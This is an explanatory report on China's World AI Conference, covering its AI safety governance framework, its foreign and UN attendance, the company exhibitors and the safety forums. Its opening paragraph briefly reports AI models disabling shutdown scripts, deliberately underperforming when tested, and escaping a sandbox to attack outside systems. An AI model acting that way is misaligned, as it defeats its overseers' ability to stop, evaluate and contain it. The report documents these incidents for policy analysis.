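The drafters also had recent incidents to draw on. They describe models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example resembles a case Triolo mentions, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Such incidents would have given the committee reason to write about loss of control even if Xi had not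 attended. The drafters go on to ask in the preface whether self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or manage.

The committee also lists a political danger, that "individual countries" use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. It thus treats American policy as an AI safety risk, two months after Xi objected to stretching the idea of security too far. This is easier to do in Chinese than in English because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

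The framework remains advisory for companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said version 2.0 was non-binding but might preview technical standards and regulations, and the committee presents version 3.0 as a way to build consensus on good practice. Version 3.0 still calls innovation and development the "first priority" and favours regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new technology under supervision. This is closer to the balance Loke expected than to a crackdown.

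Officials admit that the testing is incomplete. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said China urgently needed regular professional tests to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. Another expert in the same report described a system that would combine companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Without such tests, a regulator would struggle to enforce the "precise and effective" oversight that Xi asked for.

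Further evidence against Graylin's view that loss of control would get little attention came on 10 September, when Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Graylin could fairly reply that flagging a risk is easy, and that regulators still spend most of their effort on content control.

Schaefer's prediction of stricter releases has some early support, mostly from companies' actions. In August Z.ai, the international brand of Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3, a model better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company said it would release the weights two weeks later, after more safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The article mentions neither Xi's speech nor any order from a regulator. Concordia AI's October newsletters also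 report that ByteDance has a new safety department and that Kimi has limited offensive cyber uses.

Legislation is moving more slowly. Xi called for laws and regulations, and by mid-October experts had drafted AI laws, but these drafts have no legal force. That autumn's new export controls on AI models are firmer, but Concordia AI judges that even these are "not the end of open weight".

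## Which governments and international organisations attend, and at what level?

Foreign delegations to WAIC have grown in number and rank since 2024, mainly because more Asian leaders and senior UN officials have come. A president and two prime ministers spoke at the 2026 opening. The most senior Western official named in public accounts of the 2024 to 2026 conferences is a French presidential envoy, who came in 2025.

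| Year | Published counts for the conference | High-Level Meeting | Most senior foreign guests named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Leading figures from over 50 countries and regions | Over 30 countries | President of Brazil's Supreme Court, heads of the New Development Bank and UNIDO |
| 2025 | Over 40 countries and international organisations, or over 30 countries and regions | Over 30 countries and organisations besides China | Secretary-general of ASEAN, French president's AI envoy, UN Secretary-General by video |
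| 2026 | More than 100 countries and international organisations | About 80 countries and organisations | President of Kazakhstan, prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, UN Secretary-General |

### Who came in each year

The attendance counts for the whole conference measure different things. The 2024 figure comes from Fan's interview with Yao Xu of Fudan University and includes leading people from industry as well as governance. For 2025, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025) reported more than 1,000 representatives from over 40 countries and international organisations. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) reported more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions at the same opening. Both could be right if international organisations account for the difference. The apparent drop from 50 in 2024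 to 40 in 2025 is therefore not evidence that fewer governments came.

The chair's statement for 2026, published by Jiemian, gives a figure of more than 100 countries and international organisations, but it counts business leaders, scholars and researchers together with official representatives. A country could therefore be included even if its only participant was a professor. The Shanghai Municipal Government applies its figure of 102 to official representatives alone. Neither text lists the countries.

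The figure of about 80 for the High-Level Meeting is a better guide to how many governments took part, although it also counts organisations. The comparable figure for 2025 was just over 30, so the number of delegations more than doubled in a year. The WAICO signing probably explains some of the increase, because many governments already had people in Shanghai for it.

Photographs in Xinhua's *2026 World AI Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026) show Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Hun Manet of Cambodia and Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand each speaking at the opening. Other governments sent ministers. Laos sent its deputy prime minister, who is also foreign minister, along with its technology minister and the foreign ministry's director for international organisations, according to KPL's *World AI Conference 2026 Opens in Shanghai* (2026). The director's presence would be unusual at a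 technology fair, but it makes sense because Laos was about to join an international organisation.

In 2025 the foreign speakers at the opening had been less senior. City News Service's *WAIC 2025 opens in Shanghai with global calls for AI governance* (2025) lists António Guterres, who spoke by video, the French envoy Anne Bouverot, and Kao Kim Hourn, the secretary-general of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Kao returned in 2026, as did Dilma Rousseff, who had also attended in 2024. Rousseff heads the New Development Bank, which is based in Shanghai, so her presence is weak evidence of foreign interest.

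### The ministerial meetings

The agenda of the first ministerial meeting, in 2024, included risk prevention, safety and controllability, according to Concordia AI. There is no public record of a joint text from the meeting.

More is public about the second, which took place on the afternoon of 26 July 2025, hours after Li Qiang had proposed an international AI organisation. Concordia AI names three Chinese speakers. Yin Hejun, the science and technology minister, called technological monopolies and AI divides major challenges. Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng, described the city's approach to AI. The third was Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, whose main task was to find members for the new organisation.

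The ministry's same-day summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), is three short paragraphs long. The full speech, published four days later, is more revealing. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) complained of "unilateralism, hegemonism and protectionism", the usual Chinese terms for American policy. He promised to discuss the arrangements for the organisation with any country interested in joining, and said it would respect sovereignty and let countries cooperate according to their own conditions.

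Ma also thanked "all countries for their contributions" to the adoption of the Global AI Governance Action Plan. This is the best evidence that other governments helped shape the plan, but it is weak. Ma named no countries, and a contribution could be anything from detailed amendments to a conversation. The conference had also released the plan before the ministers met, so they can't have negotiated it in that session.

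Concordia AI found that the 2025 meeting produced no immediate results and that its significance was unclear, though it gave senior officials a useful chance to compare priorities. Because the meeting emphasised AI divides, Concordia AI thought it was mainly about cooperation among countries of the Global South. In hindsight, the invitation to help prepare WAICO mattered most. The official summary doesn't list the participants, so it is unknown how many of the treaty's 29 signatories attended.

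The 2026 meeting was much larger, but the Chinese official whose remarks China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, ranked below Ma. According to the ministry, Liu summarised Xi's speech and then invited all countries to join WAICO. The ministry described the discussions as "in-depth" and reported no agreement. The treaty had already been signed and the chair's statement released, so the delegates had little left to decide.

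One foreign contribution is on record, from Alexander De Croo, head of the UN Development Programme (UNDP). He told the meeting he was more worried that AI would arrive before the institutions, skills and safeguards needed to make it work for people than that countries would fail to adopt it (UNDP, 2026). Chinese officials at WAIC talk mostly about getting AI to poorer countries faster. De Croo supported that aim but warned that in most countries adoption was already outpacing the ability to govern it.

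### How Western governments were represented

People often say that Western governments stay away from WAIC, but few document it. The table covers four governments and the European Union. "None named" means that neither the Foreign Ministry's accounts of the conference nor the reports by Reuters and Nikkei Asia identify an official, though some may have attended.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
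| United States | None named | None named | Members of a delegation at a closed workshop, status unclear |
| United Kingdom | None named | Invited to send a senior delegation, none named | Members of a delegation at a closed workshop, status unclear |
| France | None named | President's special envoy for AI | None named |
| Germany | None named | None named | None named |
| European Union | None named | None named | None named |

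France is the clear exception. Reuters (2025) lists Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, among the speakers on 26 July 2025. China Daily reported her saying that AI must not worsen existing inequalities. She met Ma the same day to discuss cooperation between the two countries, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with French President's Special Envoy* (2025). France was therefore represented at a serious level, by an envoy who can speak for the president but isn't a minister.

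Before the 2025 conference, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, said that China would welcome a senior British delegation, according to China Daily (2025). He pointed out that China had sent a delegation to the Bletchley summit, and that Britain had taken part in a Chinese meeting on AI capacity-building that May. Chinese state media would surely have reported it if a British minister had accepted, but a lower-ranking official could have attended without being reported.

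The evidence for 2026 is less clear. Tsinghua University reported that members of British and American delegations attended the closed workshop on 18 July, but they could have been scholars or executives. The embassy science officials who joined them are the best evidence that diplomats already posted in China attended part of the event, and some of these officials may well have worked for Western governments. European standards bodies took part in a forum that year, but they are not EU institutions and do not represent the EU. De Croo, a former Belgian prime minister, did not represent Belgium.

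Two common observations about the West's absence concern private individuals and treaty signatories rather than government delegations. Thome is probably right that American representation has declined, but her examples are business leaders such as Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt, and Henry Kissinger, who had left government decades earlier. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that there was "no major Western democracy" among the countries that signed the WAICO treaty, but a government can send an observer to Shanghai without signing it.

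Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, considers the Global North's lack of trust China's biggest structural disadvantage in AI (Zheng, 2026, *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*). That would help explain why ministers stay away. The way China reports these meetings probably also discourages them. After the 2026 opening, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that all four foreign speakers had "echoed" Xi's proposals. A Western minister who gave even a bland speech could expect to be described the same way, and would then have to explain it at home.

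Western governments still talk to China about AI outside the conference, despite their distrust. British and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2026, two months before the conference, and agreed to deepen cooperation on governance, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese AI coordinator who also promoted WAIC that summer, co-chaired the dialogue. In July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu wrote in DigiChina that an American-Chinese dialogue on AI was still taking shape. Private talks like these offer London and Washington most of what the High-Level Meeting could, without their representatives being photographed with Xi.

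### The UN agencies

UN agencies took part in WAIC well before it had a diplomatic meeting. The heads of the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the International Telecommunication Union sent video speeches in 2020. In 2023, when the conference was still mainly about industry, UNIDO used it to found AIM-Global, an alliance that promotes AI in manufacturing. The next year its director general, Gerd Müller, led a delegation to Shanghai and spoke at the opening. According to UNIDO, he warned that the AI gap between developed and developing countries was widening, and presented the alliance's new centre in Shanghai as a way to narrow it.

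The agencies have practical reasons to attend because they run joint projects with their hosts. UNIDO runs its centre with China's industry ministry and the city government. UNDP is working with Shanghai on a Global Center for Sustainable Development. When De Croo met the mayor on 16 July 2026, the mayor asked for help to open it as soon as possible, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. The mayor also hoped UNDP would support the city's work on global AI governance. An agency with projects like these to protect is unlikely to criticise its host, so its praise for the conference should carry limited weight.

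The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, attended in 2025. He works on the UN's own arrangements for AI, which are closer to the subject of the High-Level Meeting than UNIDO's factory projects are. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General* (2025) is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of a private meeting between Ma and Gill. It records Ma's assurance that China supports the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance and Gill's praise for China's role, but no disagreement.

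### What Guterres said in 2026

Guterres had visited Shanghai in September 2024 to open an AI training workshop organised by China and the UN, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai* (2024). He played a much larger part in 2026. He attended the WAICO signing on 16 July and posed with the signatories, as a photograph carried by BTA (2026) shows, and spoke at the opening of the conference the next morning.

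The UN published the full text of that speech as *Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2026). In it, Guterres praised Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as a sign of Chinese leadership and called WAICO "its natural development". He described China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success" and cited its renewable energy rules for data centres as an example for other governments.

But he also argued that countries should govern AI through the UN. Every nation needed a seat at the table, he said, and "the table has now been built", meaning the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had first met in Geneva earlier that month. He asked for support for two other UN projects. One is a network of capacity-building centres, for which more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated institutions. The other is a Global Fund for AI, on which he planned to make recommendations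 soon.

Some of Guterres's requests went beyond what Xi had proposed. He said that human rights must be protected, a subject missing from the ministry's summary of Xi's keynote. He wanted humans to control every life-and-death decision, and AI systems to be proven safe before children were given them. He also called on every major AI company to disclose its environmental footprint and to run its systems on renewable power by 2030.

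The UN and China each publicised the parts of Guterres's speech that suited them. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) leads with his warning against leaving AI to a handful of countries or companies and covers the Geneva dialogue and the proposed fund, but omits WAICO and his praise for Chinese open source. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026) reports that he "fully endorses" the important propositions in Xi's keynote and would support WAICO.

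The ministry's version probably overstates Guterres's position. Xi's propositions included opposition to "overstretching" national security, which is an argument against American export controls. Guterres didn't mention export controls or national security policy in his speech, and a secretary-general would not normally take sides on them between two permanent members of the Security Council. The ministry's more specific claim, that he particularly endorsed Xi's emphasis on AI for good, inclusiveness and security, is much easier to believe. He may have been warmer in private, but only the text of his speech is certain.

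He did welcome WAICO, in words that China can quote for years. The Next Web's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* argues that his attendance at the signing gave it some "multilateral cover" that a purely Chinese project would struggle to claim. This is fair, since WAICO began with 29 members and he heads an organisation with 193.

His presence did not place WAICO under the UN, though. When a journalist asked how the two were related, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that China was committed to AI governance under the UN framework and would follow the purposes of the UN Charter (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). He didn't say that WAICO would report to any UN body. Ma promised in 2025 that it would "complement" the UN's efforts, and the 2026 chair's statement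 says only that it will stay in touch with other international organisations. Graylin describes it as running alongside the UN process rather than within it, which fits all of these statements.

### What a visit to Shanghai proves

A leader might attend for economic reasons, as Thailand's example suggests. On the day of the 2026 opening, Prime Minister Anutin told Shanghai's mayor that he wanted more cooperation in trade, investment and high technology, particularly AI. He also promised to support Thai companies at the city's import fair so that they could make the most of the Chinese market, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. These are ordinary aims for a visit to a large trading partner, and he could pursue them all without holding any view on how the world should govern AI.

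He may have had another reason. Thailand and Cambodia had fought along their border late in 2025, and the truce was fragile. Nikkei Asia's *Xi dabbles in “AI diplomacy” at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs* (2026) noted that it was unusual for the two leaders to appear at the same event, and that Chinese state media presented Beijing's contacts with them as part of its efforts to settle the dispute. Two of the three foreign leaders on stage therefore had a matter unrelated to AI to discuss with Xi.

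A leader's attendance shows that the government thought the trip worthwhile and was happy for its leader to appear beside Xi at an event about AI, which is useful to China. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told Nikkei Asia that Beijing saw a chance to present itself as the more stable partner for emerging economies, at a time of uncertainty over American export controls on Anthropic's Claude models. Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina that China's offers to protect countries from being left out of the AI economy probably carry more weight with governments that, like most of the world's, have no frontier AI companies of their own.

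Attendance is much weaker evidence of support for China's proposals than signing the WAICO treaty. About 80 countries and organisations were represented at the High-Level Meeting, two days after 29 countries had signed the treaty. Unless more than 50 of the 80 were international organisations, some governments attended without having signed. Kendra Schaefer, also writing for DigiChina, said she would not believe that WAICO was gaining real traction until a broader range of countries had signed.

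## Which foreign companies attend, and what do they want?

Most foreign companies at WAIC already make or sell things in China, and they come for customers, partners and goodwill from officials. American companies were prominent until 2025. The foreign exhibitors named in coverage of the 2026 conference were European manufacturers, and no firm evidence shows that any leading American AI lab sent staff that year.

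Foreign companies take up a small part of the hall. More than 800 companies exhibited in 2025, and Reuters described them as predominantly Chinese. The table covers only the companies that journalists or the organisers mentioned, so a company may have attended without appearing in it.

| Year | Manufacturers | Cloud, network and chip firms | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tesla, Apple | Qualcomm, Amazon, Microsoft | OpenAI absent |
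| 2024 | Tesla | Qualcomm | None named |
| 2025 | Tesla, Siemens, Schneider Electric | Google, Amazon, Cisco | Staff from xAI |
| 2026 | Siemens, ABB, Schneider Electric, Carl Zeiss | None named, though a Chinese partner showed Qualcomm technology | None named |

### Manufacturers

For years Tesla was the most visible foreign company at the conference, largely because of Elon Musk. He debated Jack Ma there in 2019 and spoke at later openings by video. In July 2020 he said that Tesla was "very close" to level five autonomy, meaning a car that needs no input from a driver on any road. Reuters' *Musk says Tesla "very close" to level 5 autonomous driving technology* (2020) reports that he expected to complete the basic functionality that year. In July 2023 he again said Tesla was "very close" and predicted full self-driving by the end of that year, which did not happen. The Star's *Elon Musk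 predicts Tesla self-driving cars ‘later this year’* (2023) reports that he admitted at the time that his earlier forecasts had been wrong.

Musk also praised his hosts. Shine's *Elon Musk delivers virtual speech for WAIC* reports that in his 2020 speech he complimented Tesla's Chinese team and promised to do original design and engineering in China for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. In 2023 he said he admired "the Chinese people's wisdom and determination" and expected them to succeed in AI, TechNode (2023) reported.

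Musk had good commercial reasons to be polite. Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, and it needed Beijing's permission to operate its most advanced driver-assistance software in China. By April 2024 its Chinese sales had dropped to their lowest since 2022, and local rivals such as BYD were putting it under pressure. Musk flew to China that month. According to Fortune (2024), Tesla was to use maps from the Chinese company Baidu, which was necessary for getting permission, and officials had reportedly given tentative approval. WAIC may have helped Musk stay on good terms with the government, but he made a separate trip when he needed a decision.

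Reuters noted that Elon Musk did not speak in 2025. Tesla still had a stand that year, so his absence from the stage did not mean the company had lost interest.

The European manufacturers attract less attention, but their aims are easier to identify. In 2025 the French company Schneider Electric released a report on how data centres can cope with rising electricity use, a problem that its products address. Siemens first showed an AI agent that plans and carries out factory automation work at the 2026 exhibition. In China Daily's *Event serves as innovation platform* (2026), the head of Siemens China, Xiao Song, praised the country's manufacturing base and its openness to new technology. He also called for data sharing and access to real industrial settings, which Siemens would need to improve such an agent.

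Peng, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China’s AI Sector*, collected statements from nearly 30 business leaders for the Shanghai news outlet Yicai. Only three represented foreign companies. Vincent Boinay of the French cosmetics company L'Oréal said that China's investment and its many uses for AI had created favorable conditions for the technology. Lee Jae-chul of SKAI Intelligence, a South Korean company, promoted his firm's ongoing work with the Chinese robotics business of ABB, a Swiss engineering group, on artificial training data that lets manufacturers test a robot's vision before they install it on a production line.

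The third was Alex Zhavoronkov of Insilico Medicine, a drug developer that Yicai describes as American. He promised to keep supporting China's health sector with talent and resources. Health data may be part of the attraction. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin reports that one firm at the conference described free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year. He knows of no equivalent in the United States or the European Union, but he does not say whether foreign companies can get the same access.

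Some foreign manufacturers also need Chinese AI for the products they sell in China. Tesla, for example, uses Baidu's maps. Graylin also mentions an allegation that Apple uses Alibaba's Qwen models in its Apple Intelligence features, and earlier reporting on Apple's plans for China partly supports this. Such companies can look for suppliers among the Chinese developers at the conference.

### Cloud and chip firms

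Google, Amazon's cloud division and the network equipment maker Cisco exhibited in 2025. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2025 to showcase global AI innovation in Shanghai* (2025) lists them in the hall for core technologies, alongside Alibaba and Huawei, two of the American cloud firms' strongest Chinese competitors. It lists Siemens and Tesla in the hall for industrial uses.

The American exhibitors seem to have been looking mainly for Chinese companies that wanted to expand abroad. *WAIC 2025 exhibition draws massive crowds* (Zhu, 2025) reports that they were actively working with such firms. This makes particular sense for Google, because China blocks its search engine. A Chinese games company that wants players in Brazil can still buy Google's advertising and rent its servers outside China.

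Qualcomm, an American chip designer, sells to companies that build its chips into phones and cars. It was the conference's only American sponsor in 2023, according to Qu, in *China's biggest AI conference kicks off this week*. It exhibited again in 2024, as Reuters reported at the time. Whether or not it had its own stand in 2026, its technology was there. Its partner ThunderSoft, a Chinese software company, showed a car operating system that runs on a Qualcomm chip platform, according to the Lin-gang Special Area's *Lin-gang companies showcase latest innovations at WAIC* (2026).

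None of these reports lists Nvidia as an exhibitor. American export controls cover its best AI chips, so it would have had trouble selling them in China.

### Frontier AI developers

The companies that build the most capable American models have had much less of a presence at WAIC. OpenAI did not attend in 2023, although its backer Microsoft did. In July 2025 WIRED reported that Musk's xAI was the only major American lab to send staff.

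WIRED's finding seems to conflict with reports that Google had a stand that year, since Google also develops frontier models. Both can be true if Google's sales and cloud teams staffed the stand and nobody came from its AI lab, Google DeepMind. The finding is best read as referring to researchers and policy staff, not to every company that owns a lab. It is unclear why xAI was the exception, but Musk's long relationship with the conference probably made an invitation easier to accept.

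It is unclear whether any American lab sent staff in 2026. Neither Yicai's interviews nor China Daily's report on the main forum, *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026), mentions anyone from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. The speakers in the China Daily report are two Chinese officials and the chief executives of a Chinese optical computing company and a Chinese chip services company. Some lab employees may have attended quietly, perhaps in an American delegation at the closed workshop on 18 July.

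Paul Triolo writes that he told a panel in Shanghai about a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for the American AI industry to set up a body to regulate itself. He added that other countries might adopt the same approach over time.

The labs have less to gain from attending than Siemens or Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their models in mainland China in 2025, so a stand would have brought them few customers. They also compete directly with many of the exhibitors. American labs have repeatedly warned about China's rise in AI, so promoting themselves at China's main AI fair would look odd. DigiChina lists those warnings among the tensions before the 2026 conference, along with cybersecurity measures that each country had aimed at the other's frontier models.

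A lab might still want to study its competitors or meet Chinese safety researchers, but the exhibition is a poor place to study competitors. Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3 model had just alarmed American policymakers, yet Samm Sacks found the company's stand relatively bare. The company was offering visitors a chance to win free use of the model if they followed it on social media.

### Schmidt, Kissinger and other individuals

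Several well-known Americans have taken part without speaking for a company or a government. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, gave an interview for the 2021 conference to Harry Shum, formerly of Microsoft. Kissinger said he was deeply concerned about AI and wanted human dignity to remain central as it developed. Craig Mundie, once Microsoft's head of research and strategy, has also attended. He wrote *Genesis*, a 2024 book about AI, with Kissinger and Eric Schmidt.

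Schmidt's conversation with Shum in 2025 was the most substantial of these appearances. Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued that China and the United States had built diplomatic relations from nothing and could build trust over AI in a similar way. China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025) reports that he wanted the two countries to discuss whether AI should be allowed to control weapons, copy itself or learn automatically. These questions are far more specific than most in the conference's official texts.

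Schmidt also said that most leading Chinese models were open, and that anyone who obtains an open model can remove its safety restrictions. His hosts may have found this point less welcome, because the premier had promised at the same conference to share more open-source technology. Schmidt could speak freely because he no longer ran Google and had no Chinese licence to protect.

Thome finds that none of the Western technologists and former officials she lists from earlier years attended in 2026. Published accounts of the speakers support this, though they name only a few of the 432 foreign guests.

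Her finding is weaker evidence of a Western retreat than it appears. Kissinger, who is on her list, died in November 2023, so his absence has nothing to do with politics in 2026. The programme no longer had American business celebrities or retired statesmen, but it still had famous Western scientists. In *WAIC 2026 takes AI beyond conference halls* (2026), published before the opening, the Shanghai government promised nine winners of the Turing Award or Nobel Prize, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Omar Yaghi, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley. Richard Sutton was due to give a keynote, and the city's party secretary met him in Shanghai.

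That may matter for diplomacy. Graylin heard repeatedly in Shanghai that AI lacks a figure like Kissinger, with standing in both Washington and Beijing. Chinese contacts told him they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. A Turing Award winner can explain the risks of AI to Chinese officials but is less likely to have direct access to the White House.

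### The pressures on American companies

American law does not forbid companies from exhibiting at WAIC. The US Export Administration Regulations generally exclude information that a company presents at a trade show open to the public. But they require a licence to supply American goods, software or unpublished technical know-how to companies on the government's Entity List, which includes Huawei and SenseTime, two of the main attractions in 2023. An American engineer can therefore give a talk with a Huawei employee in the audience, but may need a licence to answer that employee's detailed technical questions afterwards.

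The political risk is harder to measure. Qu reports that the number of American sponsors had fallen since 2019. Worsening US-China relations are the obvious explanation, although the pandemic also disrupted the event in those years. In the summer of 2026, the US Commerce Department was working on a new AI export rule, and Congress was considering an amendment to tighten controls on advanced chips. A company lobbying over either would have had good reason to avoid being photographed at a conference opened by Xi Jinping. European manufacturers had less reason to worry about Congress, which may help explain why they were easier to find at the conference in 2026.

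China puts pressure on companies too. A manufacturer that needs a Chinese permit, as Tesla did, can't easily refuse an invitation from Shanghai or criticise Chinese policy on stage. Public praise from such companies is therefore poor evidence of what their executives think.

### What China gains

Foreign exhibitors give the organisers credibility abroad. Before the 2026 opening, vice-mayor Chen Jie told reporters that top multinational companies would show AI applications alongside leading Chinese firms, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. Their presence helps him argue that Shanghai is an international centre for AI and that American restrictions have not isolated China.

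Chinese media then report the compliments. Yicai, which belongs to a state-owned Shanghai media group, concluded that international business leaders had "strong confidence in China's AI ecosystem". It based this on three foreign executives, all with business or partners in China. Schmidt's remark about the progress of Chinese models was more valuable to Beijing because he was a former head of Google with no obvious need to flatter China.

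Chinese factories can also use the conference to try Siemens's new agent, and Chinese exporters can use it to find cloud services for their foreign customers. Beijing may hope, too, that American companies will argue its case at home. The most common request from the Chinese contacts Graylin met was for Washington to take Chinese firms off its blacklists, and he thinks that tightening export controls further would cost American companies revenue. Companies that sell to China therefore have their own reasons to want looser rules, whether or not they attend.

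China has gained much less from the frontier developers. The 2026 chair's statement set out duties for them, but no leading American lab is known to have attended.

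## What happens at the AI safety forums, and do they matter?

The leading American AI labs have mostly stayed away from WAIC, but several of the Western scientists who worry most about advanced AI have spoken at its safety forums. There they and their Chinese colleagues discuss dangers that the conference's official texts mention only briefly or leave out. The forums have produced a framework for testing models and voluntary promises from more companies. Some of the visiting scientists have met senior officials, and at least one idea from the forums has appeared in an official's speech. There is no public evidence that the forums have changed a regulation or delayed the release of a model.

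Most of the detail comes from Concordia AI, which hosted some of the forums and helped write the framework. It reports carefully and is often blunt about weak official texts, but it has an interest in the forums looking worthwhile.

### The 2024 forum

On 5 July 2024, the day after the premier opened the conference, Concordia AI held its Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of Shanghai's city government, gave the first speech. He cited the Bletchley Declaration alongside China's 2023 initiative and said Shanghai would explore ways to test large models.

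Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian Turing Award winner, presented the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. He mainly argued that the technical methods for reducing AI's risks fall short. He called for risk thresholds, early warning mechanisms and more money for AI that is "safe by design", with safety built in from the start instead of filters added later.

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, had similar worries. He listed loss of control, misuse and the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and proposed devoting 10 per cent of AI research and development to safety. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported spending a third.

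The technical panel was gloomier. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, stressed how easily attackers can get round existing safeguards. The three Chinese researchers on the panel agreed with her that current techniques cannot ensure models are safe. One of them, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, was particularly worried about systems that copy and improve themselves.

Chris Meserole represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as its executive director. He recommended measuring marginal risk, meaning how much more a model helps a would-be attacker than a web search does. A model that repeats what library books say about a poison adds little danger, even if its answer looks alarming. He also wanted testers in different countries to agree on what terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses)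 mean.

Some speakers doubted the whole approach. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who served on a UN advisory body on AI, pointed out the limits of governing AI by levels of risk. She said China's strategy started from values and separated AI's immediate risks from its uncertain future effects. She called China a "leading follower" whose rules had to leave the technology room to grow. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought national leaders might struggle to agree on safety soon. He preferred "safety in parallel", in which American and Chinese specialists would compare methods first and a high-level agreement might come later.

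Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, closed the forum with what he calls the "45-degree law". He wants AI progress to follow the diagonal on a graph of capability against safety, so that every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. His colleague Wang Yingchun put the ratio at roughly one to one.

This is hard to use as a measurement. Capability and safety have no common unit, so a developer could change the slope just by choosing different tests. It works much better as a slogan, because officials can endorse it without choosing between safety and growth, at least until safety falls behind.

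### The first safety plenary and the company promises

CnAISDA's plenary in July 2025 was the first at WAIC to focus explicitly on safety. Concordia AI reported that Huo Fupeng, the NDRC official who spoke there, praised the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. Zhou had first presented it at WAIC only a year earlier.

Yu Xiaohui's speech was more surprising. He heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry that evaluates AI systems and helps write standards. He warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a danger the Shanghai Declaration does not mention.

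The plenary also produced a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The companies had promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent about their models, and advance frontier safety research. Companies from several countries had made similar voluntary promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

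The first five commitments did not change. The sixth, on research, now also covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. But it no longer names agents or embodied AI, and Concordia AI pointed out that it does not define the frontier risks. A new seventh commitment is to join international safety discussions and share good practice.

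The number of signatories rose from 17 to 22 with the addition of the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of these is known for building China's most capable models, so the promises cover little more of frontier AI than they did before.

It is also difficult to check whether the signatories keep their commitments. A CAICT website summarises 43 common practices for doing so, but Concordia AI found the descriptions generic, with little detail about what individual companies do. An outsider could not learn from them whether a particular company had tested its model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, or how the company responded to the result.

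The commitments have nonetheless impressed some foreign specialists, including Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in China and the United States. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes him and supports talks about catastrophic risks, but warns against reading too much into the agreement. It argues that the Communist Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

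A model could score well on a Chinese "safety" test partly because it refuses to discuss politically sensitive subjects, which is a serious objection to treating Chinese and Western tests as equivalent. The objection is much weaker for tests on biological weapons, because both censors and civil libertarians would want a model to refuse to help build them.

### Hinton's meetings and the Shanghai Consensus

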